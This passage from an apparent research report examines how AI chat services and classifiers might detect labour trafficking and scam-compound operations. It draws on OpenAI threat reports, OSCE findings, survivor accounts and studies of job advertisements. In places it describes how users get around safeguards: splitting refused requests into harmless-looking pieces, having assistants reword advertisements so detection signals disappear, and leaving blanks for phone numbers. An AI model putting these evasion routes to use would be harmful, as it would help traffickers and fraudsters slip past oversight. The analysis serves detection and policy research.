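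Investigators found the labour records while looking into scams. Scammers who pose as police officers or use fake dating profiles contact thousands of strangers, some of whom complain, and a messaging company has its own reasons to look for the senders. A farm that holds its workers in debt bondage without defrauding anyone online would produce similar ledgers, but WhatsApp would have much less reason to send OpenAI a lead about it.

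### OpenAI's scam cases of 2025

The company's earlier cases involved a good deal of the same office work and recruitment language, but the published accounts don't mention forced labour.

| Published | What the users did | What started the inquiry or linked the accounts | Forced labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, fake review jobs | Translated chats between Urdu and English | A tip from Meta | Not mentioned |
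| February 2025, romance scam | Wrote and translated comments in Japanese, Chinese and English | Starting point not given; Meta had found related activity | A compound, but nothing on its workers |
| June 2025, "Wrong Number" | Wrote job messages in six languages | A text message to an OpenAI investigator; company names that recurred | Not mentioned |
| October 2025, Myanmar scam centre | Organised schedules, desks, dormitories and accounts | Not given | Not mentioned |
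| July 2026, Poipet | Ran scams, advertised jobs and recorded debts and fines | A lead from WhatsApp | Raised as a possibility |

Two of these cases involved job offers that might look like the start of a trafficking scheme. In OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025), "recruiters" offered up to $300 a day for a few hours of writing five-star reviews. A "mentor" then trained each applicant, showed them a growing balance and demanded an "activation fee" before they could withdraw it. In OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025), the scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, when some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. The applicants worked remotely and lost money, and the scammers did not need to transport or confine them.

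An advertisement offering absurdly high pay can come from a trafficker or from a fraudster who only wants a deposit. A filter could reasonably block requests to write either one, so failing to tell them apart does little harm at that point. It matters more when an investigator treats the advertisement as evidence of forced labour.

"Wrong Number" also offers a real example of evidence that accumulates across conversations. Most of the activity was translation, with users translating incoming messages into Chinese and their replies back into the original language. The same supposed employers, among them Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, appeared repeatedly. One translated message from a scooter company is unremarkable, but the repetition helped show that the operation was centralised, and a filter that checks each message separately would have missed it. Once investigators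 knew the names, they could have added them to a per-request filter.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Cambodian operation that fits the general argument poorly. The scammers invited people to a WhatsApp group in which half a dozen apparent investors discussed an expert's tips. They had written all the parts themselves and translated the entire conversation from Chinese in a single request, which contained most of the deception. A playwright could submit something similar, but a reader could become suspicious without seeing weeks of account history.

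The Myanmar scam centre in the same account is closer to forced labour. Its staff used ChatGPT to draft announcements, manage financial accounts and assign desks and dormitory places. Dormitory assignments don't show whether workers are confined. OpenAI didn't say in October 2025 whether these workers were free to leave, and its earlier *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) didn't address this for workers in a new Cambodian compound to which Meta had traced related activity. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating debts, fines and visa problems as possible signs of trafficking. The Poipet users may have revealed more than earlier users, or OpenAI's investigators may have started looking for different things.

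In its full October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI says that a "meaningful share" of the activity it investigates falls into a grey zone, where requests to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the circumstances. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging interactions in isolation. In the report's hacking cases, the models refused openly malicious requests, and users asked for harmless-looking pieces of code that they could assemble elsewhere. The report is useful support for considering context because OpenAI can read the conversations. However, OpenAI doesn't say how large the "meaningful share" is, and its detailed examples of the grey zone concern software, not labour.

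### Why the cases yield no detection rate

Each of these accounts describes an operation that OpenAI caught, often after somebody else had noticed it. Meta supplied one tip and WhatsApp another. The "Wrong Number" scammers texted what seems to have been a random set of British numbers, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The company's October 2025 report mentions a second Cambodian operation that also texted one of its investigators. Published cases will therefore overrepresent schemes that contact many strangers, and a labour contractor who writes only to his own workers is much less likely to appear in them.

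The reports also lack the counts needed to measure how accurately OpenAI detects these schemes. Calculating recall would require the number of schemes that used ChatGPT and escaped detection, and calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of honest employers whose requests OpenAI flagged or whose accounts it closed by mistake. For Poipet, OpenAI doesn't give the number of accounts it banned or the number of ledgers or advertisements the users requested. The worked example uses invented figures because these reports contain none that could replace them.

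OpenAI publishes some totals, but they don't help much in estimating how much misuse goes undetected. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, a count that excludes any it missed. It also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. That comparison requires an estimate of the scammers OpenAI had not caught, and the company doesn't explain how it made one. Claims Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a single cluster of accounts, which targeted Indonesian men with a dating scam, probably defrauded hundreds of people a month.

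OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and which details to include. A report about banned accounts benefits the company by making it look vigilant. The admission that a suspected trafficking operation used its product to keep records is less flattering, and therefore somewhat easier to believe. But outsiders can't compare the descriptions with the conversations, and the report leaves out what the filters did.

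### What anti-trafficking bodies have observed

Anti-trafficking investigators study the recruitment side of the problem and don't depend on an AI company's logs. OSCE's *Trafficking into Cyber Scam Operations* (April 2026) draws on 82 job advertisements from social media and other public platforms, 750 messages from Telegram recruitment channels, and consultations with two survivors of scam compounds in Southeast Asia.

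The assessment has surprisingly little about AI. Its clearest observation comes from survivors, who described a program called "Hello World" that manages many social media accounts at once and translates messages automatically. The OSCE also lists extortion with deepfakes (AI-generated video of real people) among the scams that compounds run, but cites its own 2024 policy brief as the source. The OSCE didn't test whether AI had written any of the advertisements.

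Identical or nearly identical wording, repeated across platforms or accounts, was among the five most common warning signs in the 82 advertisements, which suggests that many recruiters made little effort to vary their text. A chat assistant could reword each copy in seconds. This would remove a sign that investigators now rely on, and each reworded advertisement would be no more likely to trigger a per-request filter than the original.

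Some of the forecasts in the 2024 brief can now be checked. Regional Support Office of the Bali Process' *New RSO and OSCE report aims to initiate inter-regional conversation* (2024) reports that, at the brief's launch, lead author Phil Bennett distinguished the uses that traffickers had already adopted from those they might adopt later, such as false job advertisements and deepfakes. Ryan Winch, who manages the office's work on crime and technology, said that criminal groups were already testing both for recruitment, along with false personas, and seemed to be starting to use them more.

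| Use of AI | Position in November 2024 | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and writing across languages | Already in use | OpenAI's cases, survivors and former workers all describe it |
| Job advertisements to recruit workers | Groups were testing them | OpenAI found text and images for jobs in Poipet |
| False personas | Groups were testing them | OpenAI found many for defrauding targets, but reported none for recruiting workers |
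| Deepfakes to recruit workers | Groups were testing them | Neither OpenAI's scam cases nor OSCE's 2026 assessment reports an example |

The Poipet advertisements are important because they document an example of a use that Winch had described only in general terms. They come from a single network, so they don't show how common the practice has become.

OSCE's method for grading advertisements can also test how suspicious the Poipet offer was. It uses 33 indicators in five categories and treats four or more, spread across categories, as elevated risk. The promise of flights, housing, visas and work permits could count as relocation and housing, visa assistance, travel arrangements and an emphasis on documents. That makes four indicators from two categories, without considering the job itself. A hotel chain recruiting abroad could reach four with the same sentence because the indicators overlap.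 The passport register and curfew notice at the remote fish plant overlapped in a similar way. OSCE warns that relocation packages are normal in some trades and that its grades can't confirm trafficking in an individual case.

A source with direct experience of the recruitment networks told the OSCE that since about mid-2025 some recruiters have openly acknowledged that the jobs involve scams. If that is right, some recruitment texts may not hide the nature of the work, and a filter could catch those from their wording. The OSCE attributes this change to only one source, so it may be confined to a few networks.

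### Former workers on using chatbots

Journalists have interviewed people whom the companies' reports describe only as users or operators. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) includes a Reuters interview with Duncan Okindo, a 26-year-old Kenyan. A recruitment agency promised him a customer-service job in Bangkok. He says kidnappers seized him at the airport and took him across the border to KK Park, a guarded compound in Myanmar, where he spent four months in a room with hundreds of other forced workers. Many of them used the free version of ChatGPT.

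Okindo's bosses gave him a script that covered a week of conversation. He wrote to American estate agents as a cattle rancher from Texas or a soybean grower from Alabama, and had to persuade at least two of them a day to put money into a fake investment. He used ChatGPT to help him sound American. When an agent tested him with a question about cryptocurrency or house prices in a particular town, he pasted it into the chatbot and used the answer. The bosses beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons.

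A filter would have found very little evidence of wrongdoing in those requests, such as a question about house prices in Alabama. Okindo's questions contained no sign of forced labour, and the ones he copied from estate agents contained no sign of fraud either. Requests to write the investment pitch would have been more revealing. OpenAI told Reuters that its model refuses requests that break its rules against fraud and that its investigators cut off violators, but it declined to discuss Okindo's account. OpenAI's statement and Okindo's account could both be true if most of what the workers typed looked innocent.

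Reuters couldn't confirm every detail of his story, but HAART Kenya, a charity that helped rescue him, confirmed that he was among several Kenyans freed from compounds. The outline of his account matched what about a dozen other forced workers had told Reuters. Two Burmese men also described using ChatGPT in other compounds. One of them, who was forced into romance scams in 2022, said that ChatGPT's poems and flirtatious messages let him court dozens of people at once.

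ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) investigation with the television programme *Frontline*, describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and chatted with more than 100 people at a time while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. The AP also had records he smuggled out, which cover some 50,000 targets in a single month.

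Koorimannil worked with specialised software that had American AI models built in. AP analysed such software with C4ADS, a security research group whose *Deceptive by Design* (2026) acknowledges their close collaboration. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* reports that they identified two suites of programs that relied most on ChatGPT, followed by Google's Gemini. IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There', Criminals Use ChatGPT, Gemini and Starlink* names two of the tools workers used: KT Auto, which translates more than 100 languages, and 007TG, which suggests replies and helps a worker manage several chats.

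If a vendor of this kind of software sends its customers' messages to a model through its own account, that account may mix text from workers in several compounds with text from lawful businesses, since AP found that the programs also have legitimate uses. The messages may never include a request for a debt ledger. The programs also track employees' performance, and AP says they let scammers monitor their workers, so part of the control over those workers may not require any document that a filter could check.

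The automation hasn't obviously reduced the demand for people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) examines how much of a romance scam language models do now and could do in future. According to a summary of the paper's interviews with 145 people who had worked inside compounds, published by the anti-fraud website Frank on Fraud (2025), about 87% of the workers spent their days on repetitive text conversations. A model could take over much of that work, or it could let each captive handle far more conversations, as it did for Koorimannil. AP reports that operators have built at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in the autumn of 2025. Some probably replace sites that closed, but they don't suggest that the industry has stopped needing workers.

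### When the person typing is a victim

Okindo and Koorimannil used these tools to commit fraud, and by their own accounts they were also victims of forced labour. Their situation may be common. Myanmar Witness (2026), a project that investigates abuses in the country, identified more than 137 suspected scam compounds, mostly in Myanmar, and found signs of forced labour, trafficking, torture or other abuse at around half. Workers at the remaining sites may be there willingly, or abuse may be harder to detect from outside.

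A person's rank in a compound does not reliably show whether they are free. The survivors who advised OSCE described compounds where team leaders oversee 10 to 15 workers each, and supervisors punish and abuse the team leaders, some of whom are also trafficking victims. The person typing the shift roster or the list of fines could therefore be a captive. OSCE's source on recruitment also said that some people trafficked into the compounds later started their own small scam operations and recruited from their home countries, so an account's owner could go from victim to trafficker in two years.

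Some of the questions OpenAI reports could have come from either a manager or a captive worker. Users at the Myanmar scam centre asked what criminal penalties people face if caught running online scams. A manager might ask that to judge his risks, and a captive might ask because he fears the police as well as his employer. Some conversations in the Poipet case were about whether people whom traffickers had forced to work in scams could be held criminally liable. The OSCE notes that many survivors fear prosecution for what their captors made them do. It urges governments to adopt the non-punishment principle, under which a state doesn't punish trafficking victims for crimes they were compelled to commit.

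A chat assistant can still refuse to write a fraudulent investment pitch, since the pitch harms its target whoever requests it. It should answer questions about escape or legal protection usefully, and can often recognise the need from the text alone. Deciding what to do about the person is harder for the company. A refusal or ban that only inconveniences a willing scammer could leave a captive short of a quota and facing a beating. OpenAI acknowledges that people who conduct scams may be victims of exploitation, and that it couldn't determine everyone's circumstances in the Poipet network. It banned the accounts associated with the operation and shared information with the authorities, but it doesn't say whether it tried to distinguish captives from their captors.

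## Studies of job advertisements: how much one text reveals

Job advertisements must be public to work, so researchers can collect thousands of them, while debt ledgers and curfew notices stay in the office. Researchers have therefore come closest to measuring how well a single text distinguishes a trafficker from an honest employer by studying advertisements. Their results seem to conflict, largely because they compared different sets of advertisements. On one ordinary job site, nearly every advertisement contained a sign of trafficking. In another collection, a classifier separated traffickers' advertisements from honest ones almost without error.

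Few studies have examined job advertisements for signs of labour trafficking. In *Online labor trafficking and machine learning*, Pradhan and Shehory (2026) searched for research from 2002 to September 2025 that used or advocated machine learning or similar analysis to detect labour trafficking online. They found 14 studies directly on the subject, only two of which used advertisements offering work. They attribute part of this neglect to the signs of trafficking, which are often explicit online for sexual exploitation but tend to be indirect and dependent on context for labour trafficking. A trafficker's advertisement for fruit pickers, for example, may accurately describe the work.

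### Signs that nearly every advertisement has

In one of those two studies, *“Spotting the signs” of trafficking recruitment online*, Volodko, Cockbain and Kleinberg (2020) examined 430 advertisements on a major Lithuanian site for people seeking work abroad. They found at least one commonly used sign of labour trafficking in 423 of them (98.4%).

Most of the signs came from a list by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. Of the 59 on that list that could apply to labour trafficking, the researchers dropped 52, such as suffering violence, because nobody could reasonably judge them from an advertisement. The remaining signs, with a few from other studies, mostly describe the job: the employer provides housing, somebody arranges the journey, or the worker needs no experience and no knowledge of the local language. These signs also fit legitimate jobs. A Lithuanian who spends a summer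 working in a Dutch greenhouse needs housing and probably doesn't speak Dutch. The researchers also coded cautiously, recording a sign as absent if an advertisement offered travel as an option or called language skills an advantage.

A sign this common is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose that honest employers placed nearly all the advertisements, so that about 98.4% of honest ones had a sign. Even if every trafficker's advertisement had one too, the likelihood ratio would be at most

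1 ÷ 0.984 ≈ 1.02.

A filter that blocked every advertisement with even one warning sign would have blocked 423 of the 430, which would have revealed almost nothing about who wrote them.

Volodko and colleagues treated apparently illegal pay and excessive hours as particularly strong signs. Both are faults in the offer itself, like the passport clause discussed earlier. But pay was hard to assess because advertisements gave it by the hour, week or month, in different currencies, and often without specifying whether it was before or after tax. The researchers had to make a best estimate before comparing it with the destination country's minimum wage. A language model could do that arithmetic if the recruiter gave an accurate figure.

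Advertisements from the same site cast some doubt on repeated wording as a warning sign, one of the most common in the OSCE's collection. Volodko and colleagues gathered 679 advertisements from the site, where recruitment agencies placed all the posts, and discarded 249, more than a third, as duplicates. Agencies evidently repeat their advertisements often, although the OSCE looked for repetition across platforms and accounts, which isn't quite the same.

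Nobody knew which of the 430 advertisements, if any, had led to trafficking, so the study can't show what share of trafficking advertisements a detector would catch. It does show that indicators designed for face-to-face meetings with possible victims work poorly on recruitment texts. *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* (2024), a study of fraudulent job offers on social media in an African country, makes a similar criticism and calls for indicators designed for online advertisements.

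### Advertisements from verified cases

*Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that one text can reveal a trafficker. Between April 2022 and April 2024, anti-slavery organisations in the UK, Nepal and Bangladesh supplied 164 advertisements from their case files. In each case, a victim had got a job through the advertisement and then worked in conditions that met ILO indicators of forced labour, which is far stronger proof than a coder's suspicion. For comparison, the researchers assembled 300 advertisements from employers whom the organisations' experts had vetted.

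The researchers turned each advertisement into numbers for features such as which risk words it contained, how long its words and sentences were, and how sharp its picture was. They trained models on 371 of the advertisements and tested the models on the other 93, of which 33 were deceptive and 60 legitimate.

Their main measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it has a simpler meaning. Take one deceptive and one legitimate advertisement at random, and AUC is the probability that the model gives the deceptive one the higher score. With deceptive advertisements d₁ to d₃₃, legitimate ones h₁ to h₆₀ and scores s,

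AUC = (number of pairs with s(dᵢ) > s(hⱼ)) ÷ (33 × 60),

where a tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the best model used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 22 keyword features | 0.867 | 0.776 to 0.940 |
| The image only | 0.866 | 0.782 to 0.939 |
| Engineered measures of the text | 0.967 | 0.931 to 0.992 |
| Text, image and a language model's numerical summary of the text | 0.994 | 0.983 to 1.000 |

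The test has 1,980 pairs. The keyword model misordered about 263 of them and the full model about 12. The row without images is the fairer guide for a filter that reads requests for text, and its score of 0.967 is still very high.

Siraj and colleagues also simulated an analyst with time to read 33 of the 93 advertisements. The analyst would find 30 of the 33 deceptive ones using a ranking from the model that combined text and image, 16 using a simple count of risk words and pressure phrases, and about 12 by reading at random. To find nine-tenths of the deceptive advertisements, the analyst would have to read 79 using the word count, hardly better than the 83 needed at random.

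This result is evidence against the claim that one recruitment text reveals little. At its chosen threshold, the full model flagged 28 of the 33 deceptive advertisements and one of the 60 legitimate ones, so a flag was about 51 times as common among the deceptive ones. That likelihood ratio compares with 3 for the invented advertisement in the earlier worked example.

### What 93 advertisements can't settle

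One false alarm in 60 honest advertisements is too little data to establish a false-positive rate. The estimate is 1.7%, but a true rate of nearly 9% would also fit the result at the usual 95% level, and the likelihood ratio would then be below 10. A logistic regression, a simpler model, raised no false alarms on the same 60, but a model that wrongly flagged 5% of honest advertisements would also raise none about once in 22 tries. An operator who checks a million requests needs to know whether the rate is 1% or 0.01%, and a sample of 60 advertisements is too small to distinguish between them.

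The proportion of deceptive advertisements is also artificial. For training, the researchers generated extra deceptive examples by interpolating between real ones until both classes were the same size. They did not alter the test set, which was 35% deceptive because that was the share they had collected. AUC does not depend on how common deception is, so a high value does not show how many flags will be correct. The table below keeps the full model's measured recall and false-positive rate and varies only the base rate, which is invented in every row after the first.

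| Share of advertisements that are deceptive | Flags | Correct flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the test of 93 | 29 | 28 | 97% |
| 1 in 100, among 100,000 | about 2,500 | about 850 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000, among 100,000 | about 1,750 | 85 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000, among 100,000 | about 1,675 | 8 | 0.5% |

At one in 1,000, a job board might still find the model useful, because it could ask every flagged recruiter for proof of registration. Siraj and colleagues similarly recommend extra verification instead of automatic rejection. A filter that can only pass or block would turn away about twenty honest employers for each trafficker.

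### Visas, long words and the choice of honest employers

A more serious doubt is that the model may have learned to recognise terms related to visas and work permits rather than deception. Visa or sponsorship terms appeared in 48.8% of the deceptive advertisements and 3.7% of the legitimate ones. Work permits appeared in 28.7% of the deceptive advertisements and none of the legitimate ones. Mention of visas was the third most influential feature in the model that combined text and image. The second was the density of risk words, which partly reflects the same terms.

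Recruiters who send people abroad have to mention visas, while employers hiring locally hardly ever do. Siraj and colleagues describe the legitimate jobs as domestic, but elsewhere they say that the two groups shared the same industries, geographic routes and skill levels. The two descriptions can't both be right for most of the sample. The domestic one is more likely, because none of the 300 legitimate advertisements mentioned a work permit, and at least one surely would have if many had been for work abroad.

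If so, the visa terms are a sign of migration, and only indirectly of deception. If honest agencies recruiting across borders mentioned visas in 40% of their advertisements (an invented figure), the ratio would fall from 13 to about 1.2. The relevant comparison for a filter is between deceptive and honest recruiters for the same kind of journey, and this study probably doesn't contain it.

Readability was the strongest feature of all. The researchers measured it in several ways, and the one that mattered most was the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the school grade needed to follow a text:

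index = 0.0588 × L − 0.296 × S − 15.8,

where L is the number of letters per 100 words and S the number of sentences per 100 words. Long words and long sentences raise it. The deceptive advertisements scored 1.21 standard deviations lower on average, a large gap, though the two groups overlapped. Siraj and colleagues explain this by the cost of good writing. Anybody can run a spelling checker, and spelling errors didn't differ significantly between the groups, but a professional vocabulary takes education or a paid copywriter.

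That seems a reasonable explanation of why the two groups differ, but it doesn't follow that deception causes the difference. The charities' experts chose employers with a good reputation, which tend to have personnel departments. A family restaurant that writes three short lines and adds a WhatsApp number would share the traffickers' style without their intentions. Siraj and colleagues warn that the model may flag small firms and employers in poorer countries. They also concede that their choice of legitimate advertisements may make the two groups look easier to separate than they would be in practice.

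Some of the other findings are counterintuitive, which is a reason to trust measurement over lists of red flags. According to the study, earlier fieldwork on social media had found traffickers using urgent and informal language. In the study's own collection, urgent wording appeared in 38.0% of legitimate advertisements and 27.4% of traffickers' advertisements, and references to money appeared in 68.0% and 47.6%. The traffickers' advertisements were also shorter and rather flat in tone. A filter written to catch pressure and big promises would have flagged a larger share of the legitimate advertisements than of the traffickers'.

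### Phone numbers that also appear on escort sites

A recruiter's phone number can connect an advertisement to activity elsewhere, whatever its wording. In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gathered advertisements, mainly from Chinese- and Russian-language job boards in the United States, and searched Google for each phone number. They labelled an advertisement risky if its number also appeared on an escort site, and safe otherwise. After removing duplicates, they had 85,841 advertisements, 2,816 of them risky.

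Investigators use shared phone numbers as leads, so the label has some basis. But it is a proxy for trafficking, and nobody checked what happened to the applicants. If a woman did escort work by choice and also recruited for a massage parlour using the same number, the parlour's advertisement would be labelled risky. A farm contractor who holds forty men in debt bondage has no reason to post his number on an escort site, so his advertisement would be labelled safe. The label will therefore miss most forced labour outside the sex trade.

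The link also comes from outside the text, since a person who read only the advertisement would not know that the number appeared anywhere else. Zhou and colleagues removed the numbers before training their classifiers, to test whether the classifiers could identify the same advertisements from the wording alone. They largely could. When half the advertisements in the sample were risky, the classifiers were right 87% to 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

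The classifiers may have been recognising the massage trade. When Zhou and colleagues applied their final classifier, which combines the votes of the individual ones, to a wider set of posts, it marked roughly 11,000 as risky, and 9,558 of those were for massage work. By the same counts, a rule that flagged every massage advertisement would catch about 87% of the posts the classifier marked risky and about 4% of those it marked safe. According to Pradhan and Shehory, survivors in massage cases reported to an American trafficking hotline always described some form of labour trafficking, so massage parlours are worth taking seriously. Still, a model that has learned to spot one trade won't help much with others, such as fishing.

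Two features of the data could have made the task even easier. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the risky group by adding pages that shared a risky phone number, and ten of the job sites in their table contributed only risky posts. Those ten sites account for about 44% of the risky posts before duplicates were removed, so a classifier could have learned a site's layout and phrasing. An advertisement without a phone number could never be labelled risky, so the finding that recruiters of risky jobs prefer the telephone is partly true by definition.

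### Why 5.3% and 98.4% can both be right

To check their labels, Zhou and colleagues had people read 420 of the advertisements and look for signs of trafficking recruitment. The readers found at least one sign in 95.6% of the 250 risky advertisements and in 5.3% of the 170 safe ones. Taken at face value, the second figure contradicts the Lithuanian result, even though Zhou and colleagues cite that study as a source for their signs.

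| | Volodko and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues, safe group |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | Work abroad, posted by recruitment agencies | Work in the United States, on community job boards |
| How they were chosen | Everything posted in about a week | A sample of posts with no known link to an escort site |
| Examples of signs | Housing, arranged travel, no language skills needed, very long hours | Vague duties, promises of high pay, contact off the platform |
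| Share with at least one sign | 98.4% | 5.3% |

The lists of warning signs differ. Offers of housing and arranged travel are normal when a worker is moving to another country, but unusual when a shop in Queens wants an assistant who already lives nearby. Vague duties and very high pay are suspicious in both cases, but much rarer than offers of housing and travel.

The readers in the American study must also have used some discretion. The study's example of a safe advertisement, for a beauty adviser in a shop, calls the recruitment urgent and gives a phone number for applicants. A strict reader could have counted the phone number as contact off the platform. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the readers knew which group an advertisement belonged to. If they knew, they may have read the risky ones more closely.

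So a false-positive rate for "trafficking indicators" means little without knowing which indicators were used and which labour market was tested. If an operator tested a filter on advertisements for American shop jobs and then used it on advertisements from agencies that place workers abroad, the share of legitimate advertisements wrongly flagged could rise from one in twenty to nearly all.

### Asking a language model to judge

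Some filters apply a written policy with no special training, and Zhou and colleagues tested a similar approach. They asked four language models whether an advertisement showed potential signs of trafficking or forced labour, then asked again with examples and explicit rules, such as marking a post risky if it had at least two warning signs.

| Model | Accuracy with the bare question | Accuracy with rules and examples |
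|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, and it can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. In the larger of the two training samples, 84% of the advertisements were safe. A program that always answered "safe" would score 0.84 on that sample, and one that always answered "risky" would score 0.16. The smallest model's rise from 0.12 to 0.81 may therefore reflect little more than a switch from mostly answering "risky" to mostly answering "safe".

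The test was also unfair to the untrained models, because they had to judge trafficking while the correct answer depended on whether a phone number appeared on another site. A massage parlour's advertisement with a clear wage and ordinary duties could be labelled risky even though any sensible reader would think it harmless. The trained classifiers could learn what predicted the label from thousands of labelled examples. The untrained model in Raad and colleagues' study had an easier task, because the faults it had to find were in the text.

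### After a chat assistant has drafted the text

These findings apply to recruiters who write their own advertisements. A recruiter who asks a chat assistant to write one no longer reveals his own vocabulary. Siraj and colleagues say that paraphrasing by a language model could plausibly raise the apparent level of vocabulary, and that the vocabulary signal is the one most exposed to AI, but they didn't test this.

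An invented example suggests how little effort it would take. A recruiter might write: "We need farm help. Good pay. Free room and food. No skills needed. Call now." That scores about −3 on the Coleman-Liau index. An assistant might return: "Our farm is seeking general workers. We offer competitive wages, with accommodation and meals provided. Previous experience is not required. Please contact us today." The offer is the same, but the score is about 13. Passages this short exaggerate the gap, but the score would clearly rise in longer ones too. The assistant would also correct the grammar.

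| Signal | What it depends on | After AI drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Word length and grammar | The recruiter's own writing | Probably disappears |
| Sharpness and colour of the image | The recruiter's tools and budget | Likely to weaken, since image generators are cheap |
| Visas, permits, housing | The kind of job | Remains, but honest recruiters abroad share it |
| Illegal pay or hours | The terms on offer | Remains only if the recruiter states them |
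| Phone number | The need for applicants to get in touch | Remains, but needs a search outside the text |

Siraj and colleagues are more hopeful about images and visa terms. They argue that a recruiter can't leave out the visa without defeating the purpose of the advertisement, and that good pictures take resources to produce. They are right about visas, but that doesn't help if the term only indicates migration. Their argument about pictures looks dated, because OpenAI found that the Poipet network had generated images as well as text for its job offers.

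Phone numbers are a more reliable clue than wording, because a model can rewrite every sentence but an applicant still needs a way to reach somebody. Even a per-request filter could check any number in a request against a list of numbers linked to known schemes. Recruiters can respond by changing numbers or by asking for a draft with a blank space for the number. Leaving a blank takes no extra effort, and many honest users already do it.

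A filter on the chat service is in a worse position than a job board, which receives a finished advertisement and can at least compare it with others. The filter receives a request and a draft, but the assistant wrote the draft, so it is equally polished for a trafficker and a hotel chain. The recruiter's own words appear only in the request. If they are short, plain and ungrammatical, they resemble those of anyone typing in a second language, and many such people use an assistant because they find formal English difficult. A filter that treated clumsy prompts as a sign of trafficking would do the most harm to migrants who run honest businesses.

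One advertisement can therefore still reveal a lot when the recruiter is careless, states unlawful terms or offers a job that isn't believable. The evidence for subtler signs comes mostly from comparing recruiters' texts, written without help, with those of employers who were easy to tell apart from them. A better test would be to add honest advertisements for the same journeys and trades to the 164 verified ones, have an assistant rewrite them all, and run the classifier again. Siraj and colleagues have published their code and the numerical features, but the advertisements have to stay confidential to protect the victims, so outsiders can't do the rewriting.

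## Experiments on detectors with and without a user's history

Developers usually test a chat model's safeguards by sending it harmful requests, each in a new conversation, and counting how many it refuses. A refusal benchmark is a published set of such requests with a fixed scoring method. Some of these benchmarks cover trafficking, but mostly with requests in which the user states a criminal purpose, which someone keeping a captor's accounts has no reason to do. Newer experiments use requests that look harmless individually. They also measure how much a detector improves when it can read the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations or the activity of other accounts.

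### Trafficking in the refusal benchmarks

The MLCommons benchmark covers forced labour only as part of a broad category. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists labour trafficking as an example of nonviolent crime and sex trafficking as an example of sex-related crime. The official test has 1,000 prompts per category, so labour trafficking shares 1,000 prompts with threats, fraud, money laundering, theft, arson, drug offences, illegal firearms and hacking. An earlier version, described in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), had a separate subcategory for "Modern slavery and human trafficking". AILuminate grades each model overall and by category, so a model could get a good grade for nonviolent crime despite a poor record on trafficking.

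*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) puts human trafficking under violent crimes, together with killing and poisoning. Child trafficking and forced child labour are in another category with abduction and child sexual abuse material. Each category has only ten requests, so a model that refused all ten might still comply with nearly 26% of similar requests, at the 95% confidence level. Most of the ten may also concern other crimes.

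The prompts generally state the criminal aim. Xie and colleagues' example for child-related crimes is a request for ways to use child labourers without the police noticing. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) required the prompts in *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, to show a risky intention that a human reader could recognise. AILuminate's prompts imitate two kinds of user, people who ask for harmful content outright and people who add a misleading excuse, such as being a safety researcher. A site manager who asks for July's payroll does neither, and he doesn't need an excuse because payroll is a routine request.

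The 2024 papers tested models that developers have since replaced. Across 22 of those models, average refusal rates on AIR-Bench ranged from 15% to 89%. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models. It audits HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that listed 81 models in June 2026. On three of the leaderboard's sets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model passed almost every item, so scores on those sets no longer distinguish careful models from careless ones.

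On a fourth set, HarmBench, the average was 67%. About a quarter of the HarmBench items ask for copyrighted text, and Stewart and colleagues counted an answer as a pass only if two judge models both gave it a perfect score, so the result doesn't mean that models help with a third of crimes. They also tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which models passed which items. The best statistical model with one such trait predicted unseen results with an error of 0.322 (log-loss, where lower is better). A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. So a chat model can be good at refusing one kind of request and worse at another. None of these figures is specific to trafficking.

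### What a high refusal rate leaves unmeasured

An explicit prompt tests whether a model acts on a purpose the user has stated. When the purpose is unstated, the scoring rules can hide harmful assistance. Under AILuminate's guidance, annotators assume benign intent and tend to mark truly ambiguous content as harmless, so a model that drew up a debt ledger for a captive workforce would pass if the prompt didn't reveal the captivity. The rule is sensible for a benchmark, since help with any honest payroll would otherwise count as a failure, but scores obtained under it cannot show how often a model helps a captor keep accounts. AILuminate also tests one prompt and one answer at a time, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge leaves out the cumulative effects of repeated interactions.

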